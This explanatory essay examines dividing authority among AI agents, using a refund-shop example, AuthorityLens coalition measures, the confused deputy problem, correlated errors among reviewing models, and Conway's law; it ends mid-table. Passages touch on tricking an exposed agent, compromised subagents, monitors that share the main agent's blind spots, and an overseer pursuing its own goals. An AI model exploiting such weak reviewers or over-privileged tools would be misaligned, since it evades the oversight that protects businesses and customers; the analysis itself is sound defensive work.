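# Splitting authority among narrowly scoped AI agents, and the failures that arise at their interfaces

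## What does it mean to split authority among AI agents, and why is it done?

An AI agent is a computer system in which a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word, pursues a task over many steps. At each step the model produces an instruction, such as a database search or an email to send. Ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which produces the next one. The programs an agent can call are its tools. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes organizations moving from single agents to groups, such as separate customer-service agents for sorting requests, troubleshooting and handling escalations. Each agent has its own instructions, tools and permissions. Long before language models existed, software engineers were asking whether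 dividing work this way among programs and teams makes the whole system safer or shifts the danger to the places where the parts meet.

An online shop might handle refund requests with three agents. The intake agent talks to customers but cannot access accounts or move money. The records agent can read accounts and orders but cannot change them. The payments agent can issue refunds of up to $200, and a human employee handles larger ones. A customer writes that the shop charged her twice for a $60 kettle. The intake agent works out what she wants, the records agent looks for the two charges, and the payments agent sends back $60.

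*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) defines authority as the power that a system grants to act on protected resources or to make binding decisions about them. For example, only the payments agent may have the authority to issue refunds. Scope is broader and covers everything the designer has assigned to one agent: its share of the task, the information it sees, its tools and its permissions. *Agentic Problem Frames* (Park, 2026) compares a scope to a new employee's job description, which sets out the mission, the limits of jurisdiction and the standards for judging the work.

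A boundary is the line between two scopes, and an interface is whatever crosses it: messages, files, requests, and shared data. The interface also includes what each side assumes about the other. If the intake agent sends "please refund the duplicate charge", the payments agent may assume that somebody has confirmed the duplicate, while the intake agent's instructions are written as if the payments agent will check. Neither assumption appears in the message. A handoff is when work itself passes from one agent to another, usually with a written summary.

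### Three layouts

The simplest layout is one agent with all the tools. In the shop, a single agent would read the complaint, look up the account and pay. This layout is also the baseline for judging any division of authority. Reid and colleagues point out that every multi-agent system inherits the failures of single agents, in addition to any of its own.

A fixed pipeline runs work through stages in an order the designer set beforehand, such as intake, then records, then payments. Reid and colleagues do not count a predefined chain of model calls as an agent system in the strict sense, because the chain cannot choose its next step. But each stage may itself be an agent, and errors cascade down a pipeline much as they do between freer agents.

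An orchestrator is an agent that breaks up the task, assigns the pieces to subagents and combines their reports. The subagents usually do not see the whole task. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) describes this as the standard layout for general-purpose applications and attributes much of the fragility of such systems to the orchestrator. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) reports a customer-service experiment similar to the refund shop, in which the orchestrator either writes to the customer or tells a database agent what to read or write. The experimenters chose this layout because agents working independently would each have to hold their own conversation with the same customer.

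Other layouts have no hub. The agents debate as equals, or they manage separate departments and contact each other when needed.

### The case for splitting

The oldest argument for splitting authority comes from computer security. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". In their airline example, a human reservation agent can book and cancel seats for passengers whose names he can supply, but he cannot print the passenger list, so a police request for the list has to reach the right level of management. The principle limits the damage from an accident or error, reduces the number of ways privileged programs can interact, and leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when someone misuses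 a privilege. In the shop, a customer who tricks the intake agent with a cleverly worded message gains control of an agent that cannot pay anyone directly.

The principle applies to agents at several levels. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists the tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, the details of the call (recipient, amount), the data that comes back, and the authority that an agent passes to a subagent. The $200 limit applies to the details of the call, so software can enforce it on a single agent just as well. Splitting authority goes further by withholding the refund tool entirely from the agent exposed to strangers' messages.

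Withholding a tool from an agent is more reliable than trusting the agent not to use it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases, even though a less privileged one would have worked. Asking a human for permission each time may not help much, since users of one vendor's coding agent approved 93% of its permission prompts, though most of those requests may have been reasonable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts least privilege among the clearest points of agreement on managing agents, with official guidance in Singapore and China recommending it, though no regulation yet enforces it. Practice is less mature for multi-agent systems.

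Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, treated a module as an assignment of responsibility and compared two ways of dividing the same small program into modules. The program produces every rotation of each line of text by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, then sorts all the rotations alphabetically. A conventional design has one module per processing step: input, rotation, sorting, output, and a controller to run them in order. The processing modules work directly on the stored text, so if the programmers change how characters are packed into memory, they must change every one of those modules. In the design Parnas preferred, a single module stores the lines and the others call it to get, for example, the third character of the second word, so a change in the packing requires changing only that module.

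Parnas called this criterion information hiding. The designer first lists the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, then builds each module to hide one of them from the other modules. He wrote that starting from a flowchart is "almost always incorrect".

By that standard the refund shop looks badly designed, since intake, records and payments are the steps of a flowchart. The decision most likely to change is the refund rule, such as how many days a customer has to complain. The intake agent needs the rule to tell customers what to expect, the records agent needs it to pick out the relevant orders, and the payments agent needs it to refuse late claims. If the shop cuts the period from 30 days to 14, it must update three sets of instructions. Parnas's approach would keep the rule in one place and let the other agents check whether an order qualifies. Information hiding therefore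 suggests a boundary around the rule, whereas least privilege suggests one around the money. A real shop may follow neither principle if its agents simply copy its departments, a tendency that software engineers call Conway's law.

Agents also differ from Parnas's modules in that they stay separate while they run. Parnas noted that his two designs could yield identical running programs. The division existed for the people who wrote and changed the code, and an assembler could merge the modules to avoid the overhead of calls between them. With agents, every refund sends messages across the boundaries, often in ordinary prose, and merging the agents would undo the split.

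The remaining arguments for splitting authority concern model performance. A language model works from its context, the text it receives at each step, which includes instructions, earlier messages and tool results. That text grows quickly. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a coding model that averages 8 million tokens (word fragments) and 154 turns per problem, and reports that performance declines sharply as context lengthens. A records agent that never sees the customer's complaints has less text to process. It also has fewer tools to choose from. *From Prompt-Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (2026) lists tool overload, a growing and sometimes contradictory set of functions in one agent, as a reason to specialize.

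Smaller contexts are a weaker reason to split a job among agents than they appear. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared agents that kept their natural context with agents whose context the experimenters compressed or padded, on tasks of increasing length. Each doubling of task length cut the odds of success by a little over a third with natural context and by about half with compressed context. Padding lowered success but did not detectably change the rate of decline. The number of dependent steps seems to have caused the decline, and splitting a job among agents need not reduce that number. The result is not conclusive, because compression may discard information the agent needs, whereas a well-chosen scope leaves out information it does not need.

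On the gains from specialization, *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) cites a report from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that an orchestrator with subagents beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal research benchmark. The multi-agent system used about fifteen times the tokens, so the extra computation may explain part of the gain. Cognition, a company that builds coding agents, objects that such designs are fragile because they scatter context and unstated decisions among the agents.

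Easier testing is perhaps the most attractive benefit. An engineer can send the payments agent a thousand requests above $200 and count the refusals without simulating a customer. Parnas quotes a 1970 textbook passage that describes the same benefit for software modules, which programmers can test independently, tracing errors to a specific part. Park goes further and bases the reliability of a whole organization of agents on the verified performance of its members. That inference is doubtful, because testing the payments agent can show that it refuses large refunds but not that the requests reaching it are correct.

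### Drexler's services and the reply

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) extended the case for division to AI far more capable than humans. He proposed what he called comprehensive AI services, a large collection of systems that each perform a bounded task, including building new services. Together they could do anything a general agent could do. Much earlier writing on AI safety had assumed that AI this capable would be a single agent with open-ended goals of its own.

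His argument for safety starts with the premise that a highly capable system does not need broad goals. A translation system can draw on extensive knowledge of the world while aiming only to translate the sentence it is given. Many such systems together do not form one agent, either. Even if each service maximizes some utility function (a numerical score for outcomes), there is no standard way to combine those functions into one, and services can compete with or criticize each other. Developers can also test components separately, restrict what information each receives, and use independent systems as checks.

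Drexler still expected unintended, perverse interactions among services to be routine. He warned that coupled services might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody had designed, and he saw no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents.

In *Comments on CAIS*, Richard Ngo (2019) argued that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, and that weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Combining them requires an overseer. To assemble bounded services for arbitrary tasks, the overseer needs a broad understanding of the world and has to follow plans over long periods, and if it has goals, it can use the services to pursue them. Ngo guessed that Drexler would answer by building the overseer out of bounded services too. He doubted that such an overseer would be competitive, because many tasks are hard to divide cleanly. Writing his own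 essay, for example, required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He also thought that economic pressure to remove humans from the loop would push the services further toward consolidation.

Ngo did agree that a superintelligence made of services would be significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a unified agent with unbounded goals. Nobody can yet test either position on systems as capable as the two had in mind. But today's orchestrators are small versions of Ngo's overseer, and one that can instruct all three of the shop's agents can combine their narrow permissions in a single plan.

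### Does risk fall, move or grow?

The opposing hypothesis is that splitting authority does remove risk from the individual agents, but the risk reappears at their interfaces, as failures in which every agent meets its own specification and the combined result is wrong. Suppose the customer with the kettle had bought two. The intake agent relays her complaint accurately. The records agent, which has instructions to look for matching charges, correctly reports two of $60. The payments agent refunds one of them, well under its limit. All three agents would pass their tests, but the shop has refunded a valid charge. Reid and colleagues make the general point that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each agent is safe.

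Let *R* be the expected harm when a single agent does the job, *P* the expected harm from failures inside the separate scopes after a split, and *I* the expected harm from failures at the interfaces. Three claims are then possible, and people who discuss multi-agent systems easily run them together:

- Risk falls if *P* + *I* is smaller than *R*.
- Risk moves if *P* is smaller than *R* but *I* makes up the difference, so that the total stays about the same.
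- Risk grows if *P* + *I* is larger than *R*.

Counting failures is not enough to choose between a single agent and a split system. Reid and colleagues distinguish a failure mode, which is how something goes wrong, from a risk, which also includes the failure's probability and severity. As a hypothetical example, if a single agent with no refund limit makes one bad refund in 1,000 requests, averaging $3,000, the shop loses an average of $3 per request. If the three agents make one bad refund in 100 requests, but never above $200, the shop loses at most $2 per request on average, so the split system is safer even though it fails ten times as often. If the single agent's refund tool had the same $200 limit, its expected loss would drop to at most 20 cents per request, and the split system might well be the worse choice. A fair comparison therefore has to give the single agent every protection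 that does not depend on the split.

Interfaces can also catch errors. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), systems whose agents debated each other's answers reduced errors by 22.7% on average, while agents that worked independently increased them by 4.6%. These benchmark error rates don't measure how severe the errors were, but they show that dividing the work can either reduce or increase errors.

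Even if splitting authority only moves risk to the interfaces between agents, that risk is harder to detect there, because tests of each agent on its own will miss it. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, and cautioned that a narrow focus on protection mechanisms can produce "false confidence in the system as a whole".

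## Does giving each agent less authority limit what the whole system can do?

Splitting authority takes a power away from the whole system only if no agent or combination of agents still has it. Together, the refund shop's three agents can do everything a single agent with all their tools could. Any protection has to come from something other than the split itself, such as a rule that a refund requires more than one agent. Such a rule helps only if the agents would catch each other's mistakes.

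### Separation of duty

Companies faced this problem with employees long before they faced it with software. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark and David Wilson argued that businesses worry less about leaked secrets than about fraud and error in their records. One of the main defences they described is separation of duty, in which a company divides a sensitive task into parts and gives each part to a different person. When the company buys goods, for example, one person authorizes the order, another records the delivery, another records the invoice and another authorizes the payment. An employee who could do all four could order from a company that doesn't exist and then pay it. When a different person does each part, employees would have to conspire to commit the same fraud.

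Saltzer and Schroeder included a similar principle in their 1975 list. They compared it to a lock that needs two keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it.

Separation of duty differs from least privilege, though the two are easy to confuse because both involve granting narrow permissions. Least privilege keeps the refund tool away from the intake agent, while separation of duty would stop every agent, including the payments agent, from issuing a refund alone. A system can have either without the other. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, the follow-up to their earlier report, list separation of duty among the practices that organizations can extend from people to agents, so that no single person or agent both initiates and approves a consequential action.

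### Measuring authority by outcomes

Chen and colleagues designed AuthorityLens to measure who can do what in a system once all its settings and checks are combined. They start from a fixed list of outcomes, called a portfolio. An outcome is a protected result with stated conditions and a test for whether it has happened, such as compensation reaching a bank client's account. Requesting and approving the payment are contributions to that outcome, not outcomes themselves. For each outcome, they work out which groups of participants (people or agents) could bring it about under the system's rules.

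A minimal sufficient coalition is a group that can bring about the outcome and would fail to if it lost any member. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with three versions of a bank:

- In bank A, the case handler has no access to payments, so no coalition can compensate the client.
- In bank B, the case handler can pay directly and forms a coalition of one.
- In bank C, the case handler can only request a payment and a payment reviewer can only approve it, so the only coalition is the two of them together.

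Three measures summarize the coalitions. In a portfolio of *n* outcomes, *r* is the number of outcomes that have at least one coalition. For an outcome *x*, *m*(*x*) is the size of the smallest coalition, and *d*(*p*, *x*) is the size of the smallest minimal coalition that includes participant *p*.

- System Authority is *r* / *n*, the share of the portfolio that the system can bring about at all.
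- Authority Separation is the average of *m*(*x*) over those *r* outcomes, which is the number of participants that a typical outcome requires.
- Principal Authority is the average of 1 / *d*(*p*, *x*) over all *n* outcomes, with zero for any outcome where *p* belongs to no minimal coalition.

If compensating the client is the only outcome in the portfolio, bank A has a System Authority of 0 and an undefined Authority Separation. Bank B has a System Authority of 1 and an Authority Separation of 1, and its case handler has a Principal Authority of 1. Bank C also has a System Authority of 1, but its Authority Separation is 2 and each of its two participants has a Principal Authority of 1/2. Banks B and C can both compensate the client, which bank A cannot do, but in bank C neither participant can do it alone.

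Principal Authority scores don't add up to a fixed total. If bank B gives a second case handler the same direct access, both handlers score 1, because neither needs the other. Chen and colleagues intended this, since giving a second person a key to the vault doesn't weaken the first person's key. They also consider every state that a configuration allows as agents come and go while a system runs. If an agent can act alone in even one permitted state, *m*(*x*) is 1.

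Suppose the refund shop's portfolio has three outcomes: answering a customer, reading an order and refunding up to $200. A single agent with all the tools scores 1 on every measure. Splitting the work among three agents, one per outcome, lowers Principal Authority to 1/3 for each agent, which is the gain from least privilege. System Authority stays at 1 because some agent can still produce each outcome, and Authority Separation stays at 1 because each outcome takes only one agent. The payments agent can therefore still send out $60 without anyone else's agreement.

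To separate that authority, the shop would have to make the refund software reject any payment the records agent hasn't confirmed. A refund would then require two agents, Authority Separation would rise to 4/3, and the payments agent's score would fall to 1/6. To lower System Authority, the shop would have to take the refund tool away from all its agents. The $200 limit prevents large single refunds but doesn't cap the total of many small ones.

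### What thirteen configurations can do

Chen and colleagues applied their measures to Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI, three programs in which a language model edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. Each has several modes that differ in what the model may do and who must approve it, which made 13 configurations in all. The portfolio had 599 outcomes, including reading private files, granting access and deploying software, each defined by its result. Replacing a password or key, for example, counted only if the new one worked and the old one no longer did. The researchers ran the operations in controlled environments with made-up credentials and supplied the approvals themselves, so the results show what an approval makes possible but not how often a reviewer would grant it.

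The table shows ten of the configurations. "Main agent" is the one that receives the user's task.

| Configuration | Possible outcomes (of 599) | System Authority | Authority Separation | Main agent's Principal Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, user approves | 597 | 0.997 | 1.467 | 0.764 |
| Codex, reviewing model approves | 597 | 0.997 | 1.467 | 0.764 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
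| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 0.896 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 0.896 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 0.922 | 1.857 | 0.527 |
| Gemini CLI, Default with reviewing model | 552 | 0.922 | 2.837 | 0.338 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo (fewest confirmations) | 552 | 0.922 | 1.013 | 0.916 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo with reviewing model | 552 | 0.922 | 1.993 | 0.468 |
| Gemini CLI, Plan | 76 | 0.127 | 1.092 | 0.121 |

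When the user has to approve risky requests, the main Codex agent can bring about 318 outcomes alone and another 279 together with the user. It gets full credit for the 318 and half credit for the 279, so its Principal Authority is (318 + 279/2) / 599 = 0.764. The user's is (279/2) / 599 = 0.233.

Full Access mostly concentrates authority that the system already had. It adds only two outcomes, but 279 outcomes that needed a second participant no longer do.

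OpenCode's Plan mode blocks the main agent's usual way of editing files, but the same 537 outcomes are possible in Plan as in Build because other permitted routes lead to the same results. In both modes, a single participant can bring about each one. Gemini CLI's Plan mode prevents much more. It removes the general tool for running commands, and the number of possible outcomes falls from 552 to 76.

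One tool accounts for so much of the total that judging an agent's scope by the number of tools it has can be misleading. A general command tool can reach files, databases, networks and deployment systems. The shop's agents have narrower tools, so their boundaries may hold better than those of a coding agent.

All 599 outcomes count equally in these figures, whether they involve a harmless read or a change to a live service. If the researchers missed a route, the true System Authority could be higher than reported, and an outcome could need fewer participants. The reported Authority Separation of an outcome is therefore an upper bound, so it doesn't guarantee that the outcome needs at least that many participants.

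### Adding agents without adding checks

Coding agents often create helpers and hand them part of the work. This replicates authority if the helper can bring about the same outcome alone, and separates it if the outcome now requires both agents.

In the configurations that Chen and colleagues studied, helpers usually duplicated the main agent's authority. Codex's helpers inherit the main agent's permissions and have the same score, 0.764 in the approval modes and 1.000 under Full Access. OpenCode's Explore helper, which is meant for looking around a codebase, can bring about all 537 outcomes on its own. Adding these helpers doesn't make the main agent any less powerful, and it gives an attacker more agents to choose from.

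How much of the main agent's authority a helper replicates depends on what the designers give it. One of Gemini CLI's helpers matches the main agent in most modes, another can do little beyond reading (0.115), and a third, which answers questions about the program, can't bring about any of the outcomes. Separating authority, by contrast, can lower the main agent's own score. Turning on the reviewing model in Gemini CLI's Yolo mode cuts the main agent's Principal Authority from 0.916 to 0.468, because the agent then needs the reviewer for almost everything.

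A reviewing agent can also have authority of its own, including access to protected resources. The reviewing model in Codex can produce 134 of the outcomes without the main agent, and 104 of these are reads. Its Principal Authority is (134 + 279/2) / 599 = 0.457, about twice that of the human user who gives the approvals in the other mode.

### The confused deputy

AuthorityLens is less informative about who makes the decision. Chen and colleagues treat delegating a task as preparation, and count the delegating agent only if the operation itself requires something from it. The shop's intake agent would therefore score zero on refunds. But if the payments agent pays every properly filled-in request under $200, the intake agent in effect decides who gets a refund, even though it has no refund tool and no formal authority over payments.

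*The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. A compiler, the program that translates users' code into machine instructions, had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records. Computer scientists call this kind of failure a confused deputy problem.

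Hardy found it hard to say which part was at fault. The code that produced the debugging output was correct when it was written, and became wrong only when someone gave the compiler permission to write in the directory. He concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the company, and no way to specify which one it was using for a particular file. The payments agent is in a similar position, because it acts on behalf of a customer, through the intake agent, with the shop's money.

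*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) gives a formal definition with four conditions: a requester lacks some privilege, a deputy has it, the requester sends the deputy a request, and the deputy uses the privilege as a result. The intake and payments agents fit this definition, but it is too broad to single out bad refunds. Every legitimate refund also meets all four conditions, because the shop wants the intake agent to be able to ask for things it can't do itself. A good refund differs from a bad one in that something besides the request established that the shop owed the money.

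According to Reid and colleagues, language models are especially prone to this failure because their developers generally don't train them to question the authority of whoever sends an instruction. An agent treats another agent's message much as it would a user's. Checking the sender's identity doesn't solve the problem. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is calling, from authorization, which establishes whether the caller may request a particular action. Confirming that a message came from the intake agent doesn't give the payments agent a reason to make the payment.

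Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and lets its holder use it. A Tymshare user would have had to supply a capability for the billing file instead of typing its name, and no ordinary user would have had one. In the shop, if the records agent found a duplicate charge on an order, it could issue a token for one $60 refund on that order. If the payments agent could pay only with a token, it could not fulfill a request without one, however persuasive the request was. A refund would then require two agents, so in this case the remedy for the confused deputy also provides separation of duty.

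Reid and colleagues recommend something close to this, with narrower authority at each delegation and a fresh check at each privileged action. Common software for building agents doesn't supply it by default. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) found no built-in limits on delegated authority in three popular frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. They ran their test on LangGraph but only inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, had partial protection. They work for a company that sells a product for this purpose. They acknowledge that none of the frameworks claims to be an authorization system.

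They also built a small broker that checks every tool call against a token and allows each delegation only to narrow the authority it passes on. In a simulated environment with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised subagent could reach all of them by default and an average of 1.5 with the broker. The reduction is large but follows almost directly from the design. The broker also doesn't solve the harder part of the refund problem. If the records agent mistakes two purchases for a double charge, it will issue a valid token for a refund that the shop doesn't owe, and the broker will let the payment through.

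### Two participants, but how many judgments?

Catching that sort of mistake takes a second judgment, and AuthorityLens can't detect whether a system has one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they count every reviewer as a separate participant, however independent or careful it is, so two copies of the same model would count as two. This is why the first two rows of the table are identical, although the reviewer is a person in one and a language model in the other.

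How much this matters depends on how often the participants make the same mistakes. Suppose the records agent and the payments agent both review each claim, and each wrongly accepts 10% of the bad ones. If their errors are independent, both accept a bad claim 1% of the time. If they always err together, this rises to 10%, and the second review catches nothing the first missed. In general, if each agent has error rate *p* and their errors have correlation *ρ* (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always coincide), the chance that both are wrong is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

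Real models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When models graded other models' answers, they tended to overrate models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given it too. A reviewing agent that shares the main agent's misconceptions would approve the resulting errors in the same way.

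More recent models also seem to make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time on the main test, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. With a correlation of 0.56, the shop's two reviewers would both accept about 6% of bad claims. The second review would still help, but it would stop 40% of the bad claims that got past the first instead of 90%.

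Statisticians sometimes express such a loss as an effective number of votes, which for *k* judges with an average error correlation *ρ* is *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*). *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families that classified pairs of sentences. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%. By the same formula, the three judges that Hossain and colleagues tested are equivalent to 1.41 independent ones.

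Some of the errors in Kohli's study may be reasonable disagreements, because the study treated the majority choice of 100 human annotators as correct, and many of the items divided them. But even on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.67 votes. Panels of human annotators scored about twice as high as the models, although Kohli estimated that figure by sampling from pooled answers rather than following individual people.

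The evidence is mixed on whether building the reviewer on a different model helps. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automated labelling for online shops, reports a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Its 21 judges together were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, and changing a judge's prompt added little. Kohli found almost no advantage in using models from different families. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies were about as correlated as models from one company, but that the correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07.

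Mixing strong models with weak ones therefore adds independence, but it improves accuracy only in some comparisons. On the main test in that study, adding five small open models to six leading ones raised the majority vote's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, but three leading models from different companies reached 93.3% on their own. On a second test, the mixed panel scored 71.3% and those three scored 68.0%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

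All of these experiments gave every model the same material to judge. Separation of duty among people usually gives each person different information. In Clark and Wilson's example, one of the four employees recorded whether the goods had arrived, which the person holding the invoice might have no way of knowing. Agents that look at different evidence may well make less correlated errors than agents that reread each other's summaries, even if they run on the same model, though none of these studies tested that.

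In the case of the customer who had bought two kettles, a second agent looking at the same two $60 charges could easily make the same mistake as the first. An agent with access to the delivery records would probably help, because it could see that the shop had sent her two kettles.

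## Why do boundaries follow the organization that draws them?

The refund shop's agents may lack the delivery records simply because nobody asked the warehouse team, which has its own database, to join the project. Suppose the customer-service team built the intake agent, the accounts team built the records agent and the finance team built the payments agent. The boundaries between agents would then match the boundaries between departments, and the warehouse, whose records would have settled the kettle complaint, would have no agent.

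### Conway's argument

In the best-known account of this tendency, *How Do Committees Invent?* (1968), the programmer Melvin Conway argued that the designs organizations produce are "copies of the communication structures of these organizations". Before a manager can assign any work, somebody needs a rough idea of the system's parts, because the parts determine the teams. Once the teams exist, they can't produce designs that would require close work between people who have no way of talking to each other. Conway concluded that no design group can be both organized and unbiased.

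He then gave a "proof" (the quotation marks are his) that treats the system as a graph in which each node is a subsystem and each line connects two subsystems.

1. For every subsystem *x*, there is a group *X* that designed it.
2. If *x* and *y* are connected, *X* and *Y* must have agreed on an interface, so they must have communicated.
3. If *x* and *y* are not connected, *X* and *Y* had nothing to negotiate, so there is no line between them either.

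The graph of the system therefore maps onto the graph of the organization. If each subsystem has its own design group, the two graphs are identical. If one group designed several subsystems, those subsystems collapse into the single node for that group in the organization's graph.

The third step is the weakest. Groups talk about many things besides interfaces, and two subsystems can affect each other without anyone designing a connection. Conway conceded in a footnote that the claim might be trivial, depending on what counts as meaningful negotiation. He later recalled that *Harvard Business Review* had rejected the paper because he had not proved his thesis. The trade magazine *Datamation* published it, and the software engineer Fred Brooks named the idea Conway's law.

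Conway's examples are anecdotes. In one, a research organization assigned five people to write a COBOL compiler and three to write an ALGOL compiler. The COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three.

### Two matrices

Colfer and Baldwin (2016), in *The mirroring hypothesis*, turned the idea into something researchers can test. They compare two networks, one of technical dependencies and one of ties between people. Task 2 depends on task 1 if a change in task 1 may require a change in task 2. In their example there are three tasks, and the only dependency is that one:

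| Technical dependencies | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | * | | |
| Task 2 | X | * | |
| Task 3 | | | * |

Alice does task 1, Bob does task 2 and Carol does task 3. The hypothesis predicts a tie between Alice and Bob, and none for Carol:

| Organizational ties | Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | A | | |
| Bob | ab | B | |
| Carol | | | C |

If *T* is the first matrix and *O* the second, perfect mirroring means that *O* has an off-diagonal entry exactly where *T* has one. Real organizations only approximate this, so most studies look for a correlation. A tie can be a communication channel, a shared workplace or a shared employer.

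The hypothesis does not specify which matrix causes the other. Conway reasoned from the organization to the design, while the organization theorist James Thompson independently reasoned in the opposite direction at about the same time. Thompson argued that managers should group together people whose tasks depend on each other. Colfer and Baldwin explain both patterns by the limits of human attention. People with interdependent tasks keep running into shared problems, so having ties only where those problems arise conserves attention.

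Both matrices are limited by which dependencies people know about. In the shop, whether a second $60 charge is an error depends on what the warehouse sent, even if no engineer has marked that dependency with an X. Colfer and Baldwin call such dependencies latent and note that they can make a system break down.

### What 142 studies found

Colfer and Baldwin reviewed 142 studies, mostly published between 2000 and 2015. Of these, 68 were descriptive and asked whether ties and dependencies match.

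| Setting | Studies | Mirrored | Partly | Not mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole industries over time | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Within one firm | 16 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Buyers and suppliers | 17 | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| Management of knowledge | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Alliances and consortia | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| All industries and firms | 50 | 35 (70%) | 11 (22%) | 4 (8%) |
| Open collaborative projects | 18 | 5 (28%) | 3 (17%) | 10 (56%) |

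Mirroring is common in firms, but most studies of open collaborative projects, which were mostly open-source software, did not find it. Colfer and Baldwin give several reasons for the difference. Volunteers can form a temporary group over mailing lists, work closely for a few days and disperse, so a researcher who checks for lasting ties will see no mirroring. A few core developers also work across the whole system instead of owning one part. And contributors often don't need to talk, because they can inspect the current code, change it and see what happens. Biologists call this kind of coordination through a shared object stigmergy, and social insects coordinate the same way.

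The other 74 studies examined how well mirrored and unmirrored organizations perform, and 64 of them concerned firms and industries. Among those 64, mirrored organizations did well in 21 studies and badly in 6, while unmirrored ones did well in 13 and badly in 10. Some studies count in more than one group. These results give some support for recommending mirroring, but the exceptions are too common to call it a law.

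Five of the six failures of mirrored organizations are examples of what Colfer and Baldwin call the mirroring trap. A company organized around its current design may be unable to see a better one that cuts across its departments. Established makers of photolithography equipment, which prints circuits onto chips, had this trouble when competitors found new ways of linking the same components. In another study, relying on ties formed under an older design led to flaws that grounded two fleets of aircraft.

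The ten unmirrored failures instead occurred because the organizations divided the work into modules before they understood how the parts depended on each other. Chrysler, for example, gave a supplier a written interface specification for the Jeep Cherokee's windshield wipers. The supplier misunderstood parts of it, the design failed, and the companies had to start again. On the second attempt, their engineers met in person and spoke by phone every day.

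Partial mirroring can avoid both problems. A firm keeps its operations narrow but its knowledge broad, so a carmaker that buys all its brakes might still employ engineers who understand brakes. All 20 studies of partially mirrored firms reported good performance, but researchers tend to pick successful firms to study, and Colfer and Baldwin acknowledge that their sample can't show how many other firms tried partial mirroring and failed.

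### The same product from two kinds of organization

Correlations within one project can't show whether the organization shaped the design or the design shaped the organization. MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012), in *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures*, came closer to an answer by comparing products that do the same job but come from very different organizations. They paired open-source projects, which had many scattered volunteers, with products from small teams that mostly worked for one company in one place. If function alone determined design, the paired products should have similar designs.

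The comparison uses propagation cost, the average share of a system's files that a change to one file could affect. Let *M* be a matrix for a program of *N* files, with a 1 in row *i*, column *j* if file *i* calls a function in file *j*. *M*² shows indirect dependencies with two steps, *M*³ shows those with three, and so on. Combining all the powers of *M*, including *M*⁰ (each file depends on itself), gives a visibility matrix *V*, with a 1 wherever a path exists from file *i* to file *j*. Propagation cost is the number of 1s in *V* divided by *N*².

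In an example with six files, A calls B and C, B calls D, C calls E, and E calls F. A change to F can affect E, then C, then A, so it reaches four files including F itself. A change to A reaches only A. *V* has 15 ones in 36 cells, so the propagation cost is 42%.

| Product | Open-source project | Propagation cost | Tightly knit team | Propagation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
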